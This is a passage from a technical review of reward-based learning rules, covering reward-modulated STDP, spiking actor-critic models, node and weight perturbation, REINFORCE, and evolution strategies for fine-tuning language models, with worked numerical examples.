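$$\text{STDP}(\Delta t)=\begin{cases}+0.188\,\exp(-\Delta t/20\ \text{ms}) & \text{if the presynaptic spike comes first}\\ -0.094\,\exp(-\Delta t/40\ \text{ms}) & \text{if the postsynaptic spike comes first}\end{cases}$$

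The trace then decays with a time constant of 0.5 seconds until the third factor $M$, here a success signal, arrives at the end of the trial.

Suppose the presynaptic spike comes 10 milliseconds before the postsynaptic one. The trace rises by 0.188 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.114, and after half a second it has decayed to 0.042. If the trial went better than expected and $M$ is +0.3, the weight grows by 0.3 × 0.042, or about 0.013. If the spikes come in the opposite order, the trace is negative, so a better-than-expected trial weakens the connection and a worse-than-expected one strengthens it.

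### Izhikevich's distal reward simulation

The best-known demonstration is a 2007 simulation by Izhikevich, described in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*. He asked how a reward that arrives seconds late could strengthen the right connection when most neurons have kept firing in the meantime. His network had 1,000 neurons (800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory), each firing about once per second, with about 100,000 random connections. Only the excitatory synapses could change.

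Izhikevich picked one of these synapses at random. Whenever its postsynaptic neuron happened to fire within about 10 milliseconds after its presynaptic neuron, the whole network received a pulse of simulated dopamine after a random delay of 1 to 3 seconds. The chosen synapse grew to the maximum strength the model allowed, while the other 79,999 excitatory synapses did not.

The narrow time window of STDP explains the result. Two unrelated neurons that each fire once per second produce a pair of spikes within 50 milliseconds only about once every 20 seconds, so ongoing activity rarely disturbs a trace during the delay. At the other synapses, chance pairs sometimes precede a reward, but not consistently. The low firing rate is essential, because if both neurons fired ten times per second, they would produce about five chance pairs every second and the trace would mostly record noise.

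In a version closer to animal training, Izhikevich stimulated one group of neurons and counted the spikes that followed in two other groups, A and B. When the network was rewarded for a stronger response in A, the connections from the stimulated group to A strengthened. In another experiment, the neurons that controlled dopamine release came to respond to a cue that preceded the original stimulus by about a second, much as dopamine neurons do in Schultz's recordings.

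In the single-synapse experiment, however, the reward depended directly on a spike pair at that synapse. An animal's reward depends on its behaviour, to which thousands of synapses contribute. *A Spiking Neuronal Actor-Critic Agent*, a paper on a later model, classes Izhikevich's tasks as simple control problems, in which a reward or penalty follows every decision.

Răzvan Florian derived a similar rule from reinforcement learning theory, also in 2007. His paper, *Reinforcement learning through modulation of spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, compared a version without a trace, which needs immediate reward, with one that has a trace and tolerates delays. Both learned the XOR problem, in which the output should be active when exactly one of two inputs is active.

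### Learning from reward and drifting without it

The success of these simulations depends on a condition that is easy to miss. The average weight change over many trials is $E[Me]$, where $E$ stands for the average. Both quantities can be written as their average plus a deviation from it, $M = E[M] + m$ and $e = E[e] + \varepsilon$. Multiplying these out gives four terms. The two terms that contain only one deviation average to zero, which leaves

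$$E[Me] = \text{Cov}(M,e) + E[M]\,E[e]$$

The covariance, $E[m\varepsilon]$, is positive if the trace tends to be larger than usual on trials with more reward than usual. It is the only part of the update that depends on whether the neuron's activity was related to success. The other term, an unsupervised drift, is the change STDP would make without any reward information, scaled by the average success signal.

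For example, suppose a neuron fires a useful spike on half of the trials. The trace is 0.6 on those trials and 0.2 on the others, so its average is 0.4. The reward is 1 on trials with the useful spike and 0 on the others. If $M$ is simply the reward, the average change is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The covariance accounts for 0.1 of this and the drift for 0.2. If rewards came at random on half of the trials, the connection would still grow by an average of 0.2 per trial.

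The drift disappears if either average is zero. Balancing the two halves of the STDP window cancels the effect of unrelated spikes, but it does not make the average trace zero, because presynaptic spikes help to cause postsynaptic ones and so pairs with the presynaptic spike first are more common than they would be by chance.

Frémaux and colleagues tested how much drift the rule can tolerate. Five output neurons received the same one-second pattern of spikes from 50 inputs on every trial, and each had to learn to fire at particular times. The network received one score, averaged over the five neurons. When the success signal averaged zero, reward-modulated STDP learned the task within 5,000 trials. It failed when the average differed from zero by only about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation. With a somewhat larger negative average, the network performed worse than before training.

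The errors matched the drift. When the average signal was positive, neurons fired their first spike too early, as they do under ordinary STDP when the same input repeats. When it was negative, they fired too late. Slower learning over 80,000 trials did not reduce the errors, although it should have if random noise had caused them.

Izhikevich's network avoided this problem because its drift was useful. His rewards were always positive, and he set the STDP window so that the average trace was slightly negative. According to Frémaux and Gerstner, all synapses therefore tended to weaken, while the covariance was positive only at the synapse whose spike pairs triggered the reward. This works for singling out one synapse, but not for tasks where the drift is unrelated to the goal.

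### Why each stimulus needs its own prediction

Subtracting the average reward makes the average success signal zero, which is enough for one task. But if two stimuli appear in random order and share one average, the weights still drift for each stimulus.

Suppose the average reward is currently 0.8 after stimulus A and 0.2 after stimulus B. With a shared baseline of 0.5, the average success signal is +0.3 after A and −0.3 after B. The trace values are the same as in the previous example, and the useful spike raises the chance of a reward by 0.3 for both stimuli, from 0.65 to 0.95 for A and from 0.05 to 0.35 for B. The covariance is then 0.03 in both cases.

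| | Covariance | Drift | Average weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shared baseline 0.5 | +0.03 | +0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12 | +0.15 |
| B, shared baseline 0.5 | +0.03 | −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12 | −0.09 |
| A, own baseline 0.8 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| B, own baseline 0.2 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |

With the shared baseline, the connections that would improve the response to B grow weaker, even though the useful spike increases the reward. The drift is four times as large as the part of the weight change that produces learning. It also tends to widen the gap in average reward between the two stimuli, which further increases the drift. In one simulation by Frémaux and colleagues, the network improved on both patterns for about 4,000 trials while their average rewards happened to be similar. Then a small difference appeared, and performance on both fell to its starting level.

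The network learned at least 32 patterns at once when it kept a separate running average for each, but could not learn even two without separate averages. A shared average also worked when one stimulus was presented for 500 trials before switching to the other, because the average then had time to adapt. The same held in a larger network, in which 200 output neurons learned to trace two paths through three-dimensional space.

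The component that predicts the reward for each stimulus is a critic, like the one in Barto's model. In these simulations, the program kept an average reward for each stimulus and had direct access to the stimulus's identity. A brain would have to learn the predictions, and reward-modulated STDP cannot do this on its own because it needs accurate predictions before it can learn reliably. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a serious argument against the rule as a model of the brain, unless the critic learns in some other way.

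Their alternative is to make the average trace zero. In their R-max rule, the trace records the difference between the number of spikes a neuron fired and the number expected from its membrane voltage at the time. This difference averages to zero for any input, so it causes no drift. R-max learned several patterns without a critic, and slower learning did compensate for a badly chosen baseline. A critic still improved it by reducing random variation in the weight changes. R-max is a policy-gradient method, which means it uses random variation in behaviour to estimate how each weight affects the average reward.

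### A critic made of spiking neurons

Temporal-difference learning provides a way to train the critic. The critic estimates a value $V$, the total future reward expected from the current situation, with later rewards counting for less. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, used a version for continuous time that comes from Doya:

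$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \frac{dV}{dt} - \frac{V(t)}{\tau_r}$$

Here $r$ is the current reward and $\tau_r$ sets how quickly distant rewards lose importance. If the predictions are correct, $V$ rises as the reward approaches, at the rate that makes $\delta$ zero. If the animal turns into a more promising corridor, $V$ rises faster and $\delta$ becomes positive immediately, long before any food appears. The synapses can therefore use a short trace even if the reward is many seconds away.

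In the model, place cells represent the animal's position. They connect to a group of critic neurons, whose average firing rate represents $V$, and to a ring of actor neurons, each representing a direction of movement. Every plastic synapse in both groups receives the same $\delta$, and its weight changes by $\delta$ times a trace of recent spike pairs in which the presynaptic spike came first.

The first reward raises the value of only the last few positions. On the next trial, that rise produces a positive $\delta$ slightly earlier, so the value of earlier positions rises too. On a straight track, the critic's activity matched the theoretical value within about 30 trials.

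The third factor serves a different purpose in temporal-difference learning than in reward-modulated STDP. Reward-modulated STDP needs a signal that already averages zero for each stimulus before it can learn properly. In temporal-difference learning, the critic learns from systematic errors, and a $\delta$ that averages zero means that the critic has finished learning. The critic can therefore start untrained and learn with the same rule as the actor.

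The actor can learn early because its neurons compete. They excite neighbours that represent similar directions and inhibit the rest, so only one cluster is active at a time, and it determines the movement. Only synapses onto that cluster acquire a trace, so $\delta$ acts on the link between the current position and the direction just taken. Most trials therefore improve the weights, whereas a covariance rule has to average over hundreds or thousands of trials. As in Barto's model, most of the credit assignment across the network comes from competition.

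Frémaux and colleagues tried the network on three tasks. The first imitated the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. The simulated animal started from one of four places, and a U-shaped obstacle around the goal blocked the straight path from three of them. It learned in tens of trials, which is comparable to real animals. Replacing the rule's spike-pair window with the full STDP window made performance only slightly worse.

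The acrobot task was harder. The network had to swing up a double pendulum using a motor at the middle joint. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the network had to build up momentum with well-timed pushes. The simulated agents usually took about twice as long as a near-optimal controller, although the best came close to its time.

In the third task, the agent moved a cart along a short rail to swing a pole upright and keep it there. The median agent needed about 3,500 trials to keep the pole up for more than 10 seconds 100 times. A comparable actor-critic without spiking neurons did slightly better, and the random timing of the spikes probably explains the difference. The spiking agents needed a learning rate that fell as their rewards improved.

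The critic was made of neurons, but the program calculated $\delta$ from their activity and the reward. Frémaux and colleagues sketched a circuit that could do this by using delayed inhibition to subtract the earlier value from the present one, but they did not simulate it. The model thus shows that spiking neurons can learn from a temporal-difference error, but not whether they can produce one accurate enough to be useful.

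### When policy-gradient rules fail

Agents using R-max without a critic made no visible progress in the same maze, and replacing the reward with $\delta$ in the actor's rule brought no notable improvement. This is surprising at first, because R-max had been the better rule for learning spike patterns. An earlier study of the water maze explains the difference.

In *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space*, Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues (2009) connected 100 place cells to 360 action cells arranged in a ring. Every 200 milliseconds, a simulated rat chose a direction from the action cells' combined firing rates. It received a reward for reaching a platform and a punishment for hitting a wall. Varying a single parameter shifted the learning rule gradually from a pure policy-gradient rule to a purely Hebbian one, which strengthens whatever was active before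 a reward.

Every version learned the maze within 20 trials when connections between the action cells were weak or absent. When the connections were strong enough to form a single cluster of activity, only versions with a substantial Hebbian component did so, and the policy-gradient rule failed.

The policy-gradient trace can reinforce the wrong action because it measures how far a cell's spike count deviates from its expected value, whereas the rat's choice depends on the total count. Suppose the cell for "right" receives strong input and is expected to fire 10 spikes in the decision period, while the cell for "left" is expected to fire 1. By chance, "right" fires 9 and "left" fires 2, so the rat goes right and finds the platform. But the trace for "right" is 9 − 10 = −1 and the trace for "left" is 2 − 1 = +1, so the reward weakens the correct choice and strengthens the wrong one. A Hebbian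 trace would be far larger for "right". The problem is worst for cells in the active cluster, because they fire about 16 spikes per decision and their random deviations are large.

Such errors average out if the weights change very slowly. The "failure" in the study's subtitle therefore means that the rule doesn't learn as quickly as rats, which need only tens of trials. It doesn't show that the rule's average weight change is in the wrong direction. Vasilaki and colleagues found that the policy-gradient rule still worked when decisions depended on less than one spike per neuron, because every spike is then unexpected and pushes the decision toward the chosen direction.

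The two results are compatible because the effect of a Hebbian component depends on the task. It is harmful when the target is a precise spike pattern that ordinary STDP would distort, but it speeds up learning when high activity reliably marks the neurons that made the choice. In the second case, the designer has already solved much of the spatial credit assignment problem through the wiring of the output layer.

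### One trained layer and useful inputs

In the maze and pendulum models, learning changed only the connections from the place cells to the actor and critic neurons. The trained synapses on the actor fed directly into the neurons that controlled behaviour. The place cells were built into the models and represented the animal's position in a form that a single layer could use. The pattern-learning networks of 2010 also had a single trained layer.

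Supplying the inputs in this way becomes impractical for tasks with many variables. With ten place cells per dimension, a two-dimensional maze needs 100 cells, the four-variable pendulum task needs 10,000, and a ten-variable task needs 10 billion. Frémaux and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to earlier models in which place cells emerged from thousands of simulated retinal pixels through unsupervised Hebbian learning. Such inputs reflect what is common in the animal's surroundings, which may not be what matters for reward.

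Some networks did have hidden neurons. In *Stochastic gradient ascent learning with spike timing dependent plasticity*, Vieira, Arévalo and Pawelzik (2011) trained a network with ten hidden neurons to compute XOR, which requires at least one layer between the raw inputs and the output. However, ten hidden neurons with random, fixed connections may already separate the four input combinations well enough for an output neuron to learn the answer, so success on XOR is weak evidence of how well reward trains a hidden layer.

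Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, worked out mathematically when the rule should succeed. They applied this analysis to an experiment in which monkeys learned to raise the firing rate of a single cortical neuron for a reward. Finding that neuron among so many is a hard credit assignment problem, but the synapses that had to change could be the neuron's own inputs, as in Izhikevich's simulation.

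More recent work has broadened the rule's uses more clearly than it has advanced the rule itself. *A spiking neural network for active efficient coding*, from January 2025, applies reward-modulated STDP to an agent that acts in an environment. According to the paper, earlier researchers had used the rule to classify handwritten digits, and a previous spiking agent had handled only a logic gate and a simple 19-state task. In December 2025, *Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning* applied the three-factor actor-critic to memristors, electronic components whose resistance can store a weight, and again used a T-maze and the Morris water maze as test tasks.

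Adding trained layers is difficult because the shortcut that works for the actor fails for hidden neurons. Strengthening an active actor neuron's inputs after a success makes sense because that neuron supports the chosen movement, but an active hidden neuron may have helped or hindered, like neurons A and B in the small network at the start. With a shared $\delta$, a hidden neuron's contribution can be judged only from the covariance between its activity and the reward, and every other neuron that varies at the same time adds noise to that reward.

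## Learning from random perturbations and one broadcast reward

Other neurons' activity obscures a hidden neuron's effect on the reward, but enough trials can reveal it. If each neuron's activity contains independent random noise, the covariance between that noise and the outcome is, on average, proportional to the error that backpropagation would have computed. Perturbation learning therefore adds a little noise to the network, measures whether the outcome got better or worse, and sends the result to every connection as the same single number. Each weight then changes to favour the noise if the outcome improved, or to oppose it if the outcome worsened.

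### From noise to a gradient

Neurons A and B from the earlier example feed the output through weights of +2 and −1, and backpropagation gave them errors of −2 and +1. A small increase in A's input therefore lowers the loss at a rate of 2, while one in B's input raises it at a rate of 1. Suppose that on each trial, separate coin flips determine whether each neuron's input receives noise of +0.1 or −0.1. The loss then changes by roughly −2 times A's noise plus 1 times B's noise. Each neuron receives this change, multiplies it by its own noise and divides by the noise variance, 0.01.

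| Noise in A | Noise in B | Change in loss | Estimated error of A | Estimated error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −3 | +3 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −3 | +3 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | −2 | +1 |

Every single estimate is wrong, and half of those for B have the wrong sign, but the averages are exactly the errors from backpropagation. The same holds for any number of neurons. If $g_k$ is the true error of neuron $k$ and $\xi_k$ its noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, the change in the loss is about $\Delta L = \sum_k g_k \xi_k$, and

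$$\frac{E[\Delta L\,\xi_i]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_k g_k\,E[\xi_k \xi_i] = g_i$$

The noise in different neurons is independent, so every term except the one for neuron $i$ averages to zero. Multiplying the estimate by the presynaptic activity $x_j$ gives the rule known as node perturbation:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma^2}\,\xi_i\,x_j$$

This is a three-factor rule with $\Delta L$ as the third factor. The postsynaptic factor is the noise in the neuron, not its whole activity. Because the noise averages to zero, the rule avoids the unsupervised drift that disrupted reward-modulated STDP. The network has to process each input twice, once with noise and once without, to obtain $\Delta L$.

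*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbation learning as accepting a perturbation if the loss falls and otherwise trying another. In the paper's equations, however, a harmful perturbation moves the weights in the opposite direction, so those trials also contribute to learning.

Weight perturbation adds noise $\psi_{ij}$ to each weight instead:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma^2}\,\psi_{ij}$$

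Weight perturbation works for the same reason, but its update contains neither presynaptic nor postsynaptic activity. It is therefore not strictly a three-factor rule, but it is attractive for hardware because it doesn't need those signals. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) point out that each artificial synapse can calculate its update from its own noise and the broadcast number, whereas node perturbation needs an additional circuit to multiply the neuron's noise by the input.

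### REINFORCE and modern policy gradients

In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, a rule for networks whose neurons are random to begin with. Suppose neuron $i$ fires ($y_i = 1$) with probability $p_i$ and otherwise stays silent ($y_i = 0$). The average reward is the sum, over all possible patterns of activity, of the pattern's probability $P$ times its reward $r$. A weight affects only the probabilities, and the slope of $P$ equals $P$ times the slope of $\log P$, so the gradient of the average reward is

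$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial w_{ij}} = E\left[r\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial w_{ij}}\right]$$

If $p_i$ is a logistic function of the neuron's summed input, the slope of $\log P$ is $(y_i - p_i)\,x_j$, which gives the update

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(r - b)\,(y_i - p_i)\,x_j$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the expected reward. A neuron that fires with a probability of 0.2 has a postsynaptic factor of +0.8 when it fires and −0.2 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. The factor is therefore the neuron's own noise. If the neuron has Gaussian noise instead, the factor becomes $\xi_i/\sigma^2$, and REINFORCE turns into node perturbation with a baseline in place of the noise-free run. The trace in the R-max rule, spikes fired minus spikes expected, is a version of the same factor for spiking neurons.

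Modern policy-gradient methods start from the same formula, but in most of them only the choice of action is random. The hidden neurons have no noise, and backpropagation computes how each weight affects the probability of the chosen action. The reward determines only whether that action should become more or less likely. PPO and GRPO, the two most common methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, work this way. A whole response may receive a single score, but backpropagation distributes the credit among billions of weights. Their success is therefore not evidence that a broadcast reward alone can train a deep network. The relevant test is REINFORCE with noisy hidden neurons, which does not use backpropagation.

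### The cost of using one number

A single trial gives a poor estimate of the gradient, and the estimate gets worse as the number $N$ of perturbed quantities grows. The change in the loss can only stretch, shrink or reverse the noise vector, so the estimate always lies along that vector. To find the angle between the estimate and the gradient, choose coordinates in which the gradient lies along the first axis. For Gaussian noise, the cosine of the angle, ignoring its sign, is

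$$|\cos\theta| = \frac{|\xi_1|}{\sqrt{\xi_1^2 + \dots + \xi_N^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

because each component has a typical size of $\sigma$, which makes the whole vector about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ long. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and a cosine of 0 means one at right angles to the gradient.

A common test network for recognising handwritten digits has 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Adding noise to its 110 hidden and output neurons gives a typical cosine of about 0.1, an angle of 84.5 degrees. Adding noise to its 79,510 weights (including biases, the adjustable constants added to each neuron's input) gives a typical cosine of about 0.004, or 89.8 degrees.

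Averaging gradient estimates over several perturbations reduces the error, but slowly. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) gives the mean squared error of an average over $P$ perturbations as $(N+1)/P$ times the squared length of the gradient, where $N$ is the number of neurons or weights perturbed. To make the typical error no larger than the gradient itself, the network would need to average over 111 perturbations when perturbing its neurons, or 79,511 when perturbing its weights.

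A poor angle does not in itself prevent learning. With the same learning rate, the average step moves as far along the gradient as a step of backpropagation. The trouble is that each step also moves about $\sqrt{N}$ times as far sideways, and where the loss is curved, sideways movement raises it. For large $N$, the expected change in the loss is roughly

$$E[\Delta L] \approx -\eta\,|g|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,|g|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

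where $|g|$ is the length of the gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ the sum of the curvatures in all $N$ directions. If every direction is equally curved, this sum is proportional to $N$. The learning rate must then be about $N$ times smaller than for backpropagation, and learning takes about $N$ times as many steps. If most directions are nearly flat, the penalty can be much smaller. Much of the disagreement about perturbation learning comes down to which of these cases applies.

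In 2005, Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung calculated exactly how much slower perturbation rules are than gradient descent in single-layer linear networks. With the best learning rate for each rule, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, node perturbation would be 10 times slower than gradient descent, and weight perturbation 7,840 times slower.

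*Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2023) reports that Naoki Hiratani and colleagues tested node perturbation in deeper networks in 2022. They found that it needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, depending on the network's depth and width. Training was also often unstable. If a network cannot match its targets exactly, the errors on individual examples never disappear, so the noise keeps moving the weights at random and they can grow without limit. Normalising the weights prevents this.

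### Perturbing neurons or weights

Node perturbation can lose its apparent advantage when a task extends over time, as Paul Züge, Christian Klos and Raoul-Martin Memmesheimer showed in 2023. The results above seem to favour it because a network usually has far fewer neurons than weights. But node perturbation adds fresh noise to every neuron at every time step, whereas weight perturbation can keep the same noise in the weights for a whole trial. If 100 neurons with 100 inputs each work on a task for 1,000 time steps, node perturbation uses 100,000 random numbers and weight perturbation only 10,000. If the inputs also vary in only a few ways, many of the weight changes don't affect the outcome and add little noise to the feedback. Under these conditions, weight perturbation learns at least as well as node perturbation.

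Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they can have more neurons than weights. The first layer of one network tested by Oripov and colleagues has 480 weights but 37,632 neurons.

Oripov and colleagues also question whether the quality of the gradient estimate is the right measure. In their simulations, the time needed to estimate the gradient accurately grew in proportion to the number of perturbed quantities, as theory predicts. But the time needed to reach a given task accuracy did not, and often fell as the network grew. They report accuracy comparable to backpropagation for networks with up to about a million weights. These results are possible if the extra weights in a larger network add little to the total curvature.

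### Weight perturbation on handwritten digits

Inoue gives the most detailed comparison on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The article appeared in October 2026, but its experiments come from Inoue's 2023 master's thesis. The main network was the 110-neuron network described above.

| Training | Weight perturbation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
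| 10 epochs (passes through the training images) | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| 10 epochs, five hidden layers | 73.1% | not reported |
| 450,000 updates | about 97% | 97.5–98% at its early peak |

The long runs show that weight perturbation can come close to backpropagation in a small network, but it needs a very large amount of training. With batches of 4,000 images, 450,000 updates amount to 30,000 epochs. Weight perturbation eventually overtook backpropagation in these runs, but only because backpropagation's accuracy had fallen to about 94 percent after overtraining.

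The ten-epoch result is harder to interpret because ten epochs with batches of 2,000 images are only 300 updates. If each update used a single perturbation, the network received only 300 feedback values and could move its 79,510 weights along only 300 random directions. Reaching 90.2 percent this way would be surprising, especially since Inoue's runs with batches of 1,000 images took about 50,000 updates to reach 92 to 93 percent. The code and run logs are not available, so the long runs are more reliable evidence.

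Depth made training less stable. At a batch size of 4,000, a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons improved at first and then collapsed. At 10,000, it reached about 93 percent. Averaging ten perturbations per update or lowering the learning rate also stabilised training, but the network did not match backpropagation within the training time available.

Inoue also proves that weight perturbation can follow the path of gradient descent as closely as desired if each update averages enough sufficiently small perturbations. One broadcast reward is therefore enough in principle, but the proof gives no useful limit on how many perturbations each update needs, which is still the practical question.

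### A second broadcast number

If a network chooses its actions at random, its hidden neurons face an additional source of noise. The reward depends on the action that happened to come up, and noise in a hidden neuron changes only the odds. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, address this problem by adding another broadcast number. They compare their rule, NRL, with reward-modulated Hebbian learning, or RMHL, which in their version multiplies the neuron's noise by the input and the reward prediction error $\delta$:

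$$\text{RMHL:}\quad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta \sum_t \xi_i(t)\,x_j(t) \qquad\qquad \text{NRL:}\quad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta \sum_t \rho(t)\,\frac{\xi_i(t)}{|\xi(t)|^2}\,x_j(t)$$

The sums run over the time steps since the last reward and act as an eligibility trace that does not decay. The new number, $\rho$, is the log-probability of the chosen action with noise minus its log-probability without noise. A positive $\rho$ means the noise made the chosen action more likely.

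For example, suppose a network chooses left or right with equal probability, and noise in one hidden neuron raises the probability of going right to 0.51. Going right earns a reward of 1, going left earns nothing, and the expected reward is 0.5. Leaving aside the normalisation, the two rules multiply the neuron's noise by these numbers:

| Action | Probability | $\delta$ | $\rho$ | RMHL ($\delta$) | NRL ($\delta\rho$) |
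|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.51 | +0.5 | +0.0198 | +0.5 | +0.0099 |
| Left | 0.49 | −0.5 | −0.0202 | −0.5 | +0.0101 |
| Average | | | | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Both rules reinforce the helpful noise by the same amount on average. But the number in RMHL switches between +0.5 and −0.5 depending on the action, so after 2,500 trials the random part of the average would still be as large as the useful part. The number in NRL is almost the same after either action. In effect, $\rho$ measures how the noise affected the choice, and $\delta$ measures how good the choice was. If the network goes left and earns nothing, $\delta$ is negative, and $\rho$ is also negative because the noise had made that mistake less likely.

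García Fernández and colleagues tested both rules on reaching a target on a ring, swinging up an acrobot and balancing a pole on a cart. With one hidden layer, NRL ended close to a version trained with exact gradients on all three tasks, while RMHL did far worse. With two or three hidden layers, NRL still solved the acrobot and pole tasks, though it learned more slowly as depth increased, while RMHL barely improved.

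The comparison is limited because each result averages only five runs and the exact-gradient version, without a critic, was not a strong reinforcement learning method. García Fernández and colleagues also had to add explicit noise to RMHL because the original version, which infers the noise from the neurons' activity, was too unstable.

NRL also requires more of the network than a reward signal does, because every synapse needs to receive $\rho$ at every time step, and calculating $\rho$ requires the network's output without noise. On the acrobot, an average over as few as two noisy runs could replace the noise-free run. The other neurons' noise still affects $\rho$, so the problem of perturbing many quantities at once remains. Longer delays make this problem worse, because the trace accumulates noise from more time steps before the reward arrives.

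### Getting more out of the noise

Dalm and colleagues reduce the noise in the weight changes by removing correlations between the inputs to each layer. If two pixels in an image are nearly always equally bright, a random error in a neuron's update shifts both of their weights in the same direction. The two mistakes then add up whenever a similar image appears. If the inputs vary independently, such mistakes partly cancel. Before each layer, the method multiplies the inputs $x$ by a matrix $R$ to get $x^\star = Rx$, and it adjusts $R$ as follows:

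$$R \leftarrow R - \alpha\left(x^\star x^{\star\top} - \mathrm{diag}\big((x^\star)^2\big)\right)R$$

The expression in brackets contains only the products of different inputs, so $R$ stops changing when these products average to zero. The adjustment uses only activity within the layer.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a single-layer network trained by node perturbation with decorrelation did slightly better than one trained by ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation with decorrelation did better than both, so part of the benefit of decorrelation is unrelated to perturbations. Decorrelation also improved backpropagation when a network learned to predict the forces in a robot arm's joints. The best perturbation rule had a test loss of 9.79, compared with 9.48 for ordinary backpropagation and 7.02 for backpropagation with decorrelation.

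On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, a six-layer network trained with decorrelation and one noise sample per update learned almost nothing. With 100 samples per update, the most accurate version of the rule closely followed backpropagation's learning curve. Because this version perturbs each layer separately, 100 samples would amount to about 600 noisy runs of the network per update.

Noise becomes much more informative if the network measures more than the loss. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, studied networks whose neurons produce binary outputs and need noise to fire at all. When neuron $i$ fluctuates at random, the input to each neuron $j$ in the next layer fluctuates with it, in proportion to the weight between them. The weight can therefore be estimated as

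$$\hat{w}_{ji} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_j, y_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_i)}$$

where $h_j$ is the summed input to neuron $j$ and $y_i$ the output of neuron $i$. The network then passes the output error backwards through the estimated weights, as backpropagation does through the real ones.

In the simplest test, learning a sine curve, this method had a mean squared error of 0.00056, compared with 0.00057 for backpropagation. The error was 0.027 for node perturbation and 0.035 for a rule that related each neuron's fluctuations directly to the loss. On a subset of MNIST with 1,000 training images, estimating the weights gave 88.7 percent accuracy with two hidden layers and 86.3 percent with four, compared with 89.1 and 88.2 percent for backpropagation.

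Each noisy run provides a measurement for every neuron in the next layer instead of one number for the whole network. The weights are also the same for all inputs and change slowly, so the network can pool measurements from many images, whereas the gradient is different for each image. But this method gives up the broadcast reward. Each neuron gets its own error, and the noise is used only to find the weights that carry it.

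### Evolution strategies for language models

The largest test of scalar feedback so far comes from evolution strategies, a family of methods that create many slightly altered copies of a network and combine them according to their scores. The version now used for language models is weight perturbation with several perturbations per update:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{P} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

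Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\varepsilon_n$ the random noise in copy $n$, $P$ the number of copies and $\alpha$ the step size. $Z_n$ is copy $n$'s reward minus the average reward of all copies, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The method gives every weight the same feedback, even in networks with billions of weights, although like any form of weight perturbation it is not strictly a three-factor rule.

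Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune, or further train, seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each update used only 30 copies, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Evolution strategies still outperformed two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models. They improved a model with 3 billion weights from 10 to 60.5 percent correct, while the better of the two reinforcement learning methods reached 32.5 percent. With 7 billion weights, evolution strategies reached 66.8 percent and the better reinforcement learning method 55.1 percent.

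By the earlier calculation, this should hardly work. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, estimate that with 30 copies and 7 billion weights, each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient. Their explanation is that most of those directions are nearly flat. In simplified form, they give the expected change in reward per update as

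$$E[\Delta R] \approx \alpha\,s - \frac{\alpha^2}{2P}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

where $s$ is the gain from moving along the gradient and does not depend on the number of copies, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is again the total curvature. More copies reduce only the penalty for moving sideways. Once that penalty is small, additional copies bring no further benefit, however inaccurate the estimate still is. In a 7-billion-weight model learning small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update did level off at about 30 copies, although the sideways movement would have continued to shrink with more.

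The same analysis explains why the original model kept improving even though all 30 copies performed worse than it for much of the training. With so many weights, random perturbations are almost identical in length, so curvature lowers the reward of every copy by a similar amount. Subtracting the average reward removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. With smaller perturbations, some copies beat the original, but the model learned more slowly because small irregularities in the reward hid the differences between directions.

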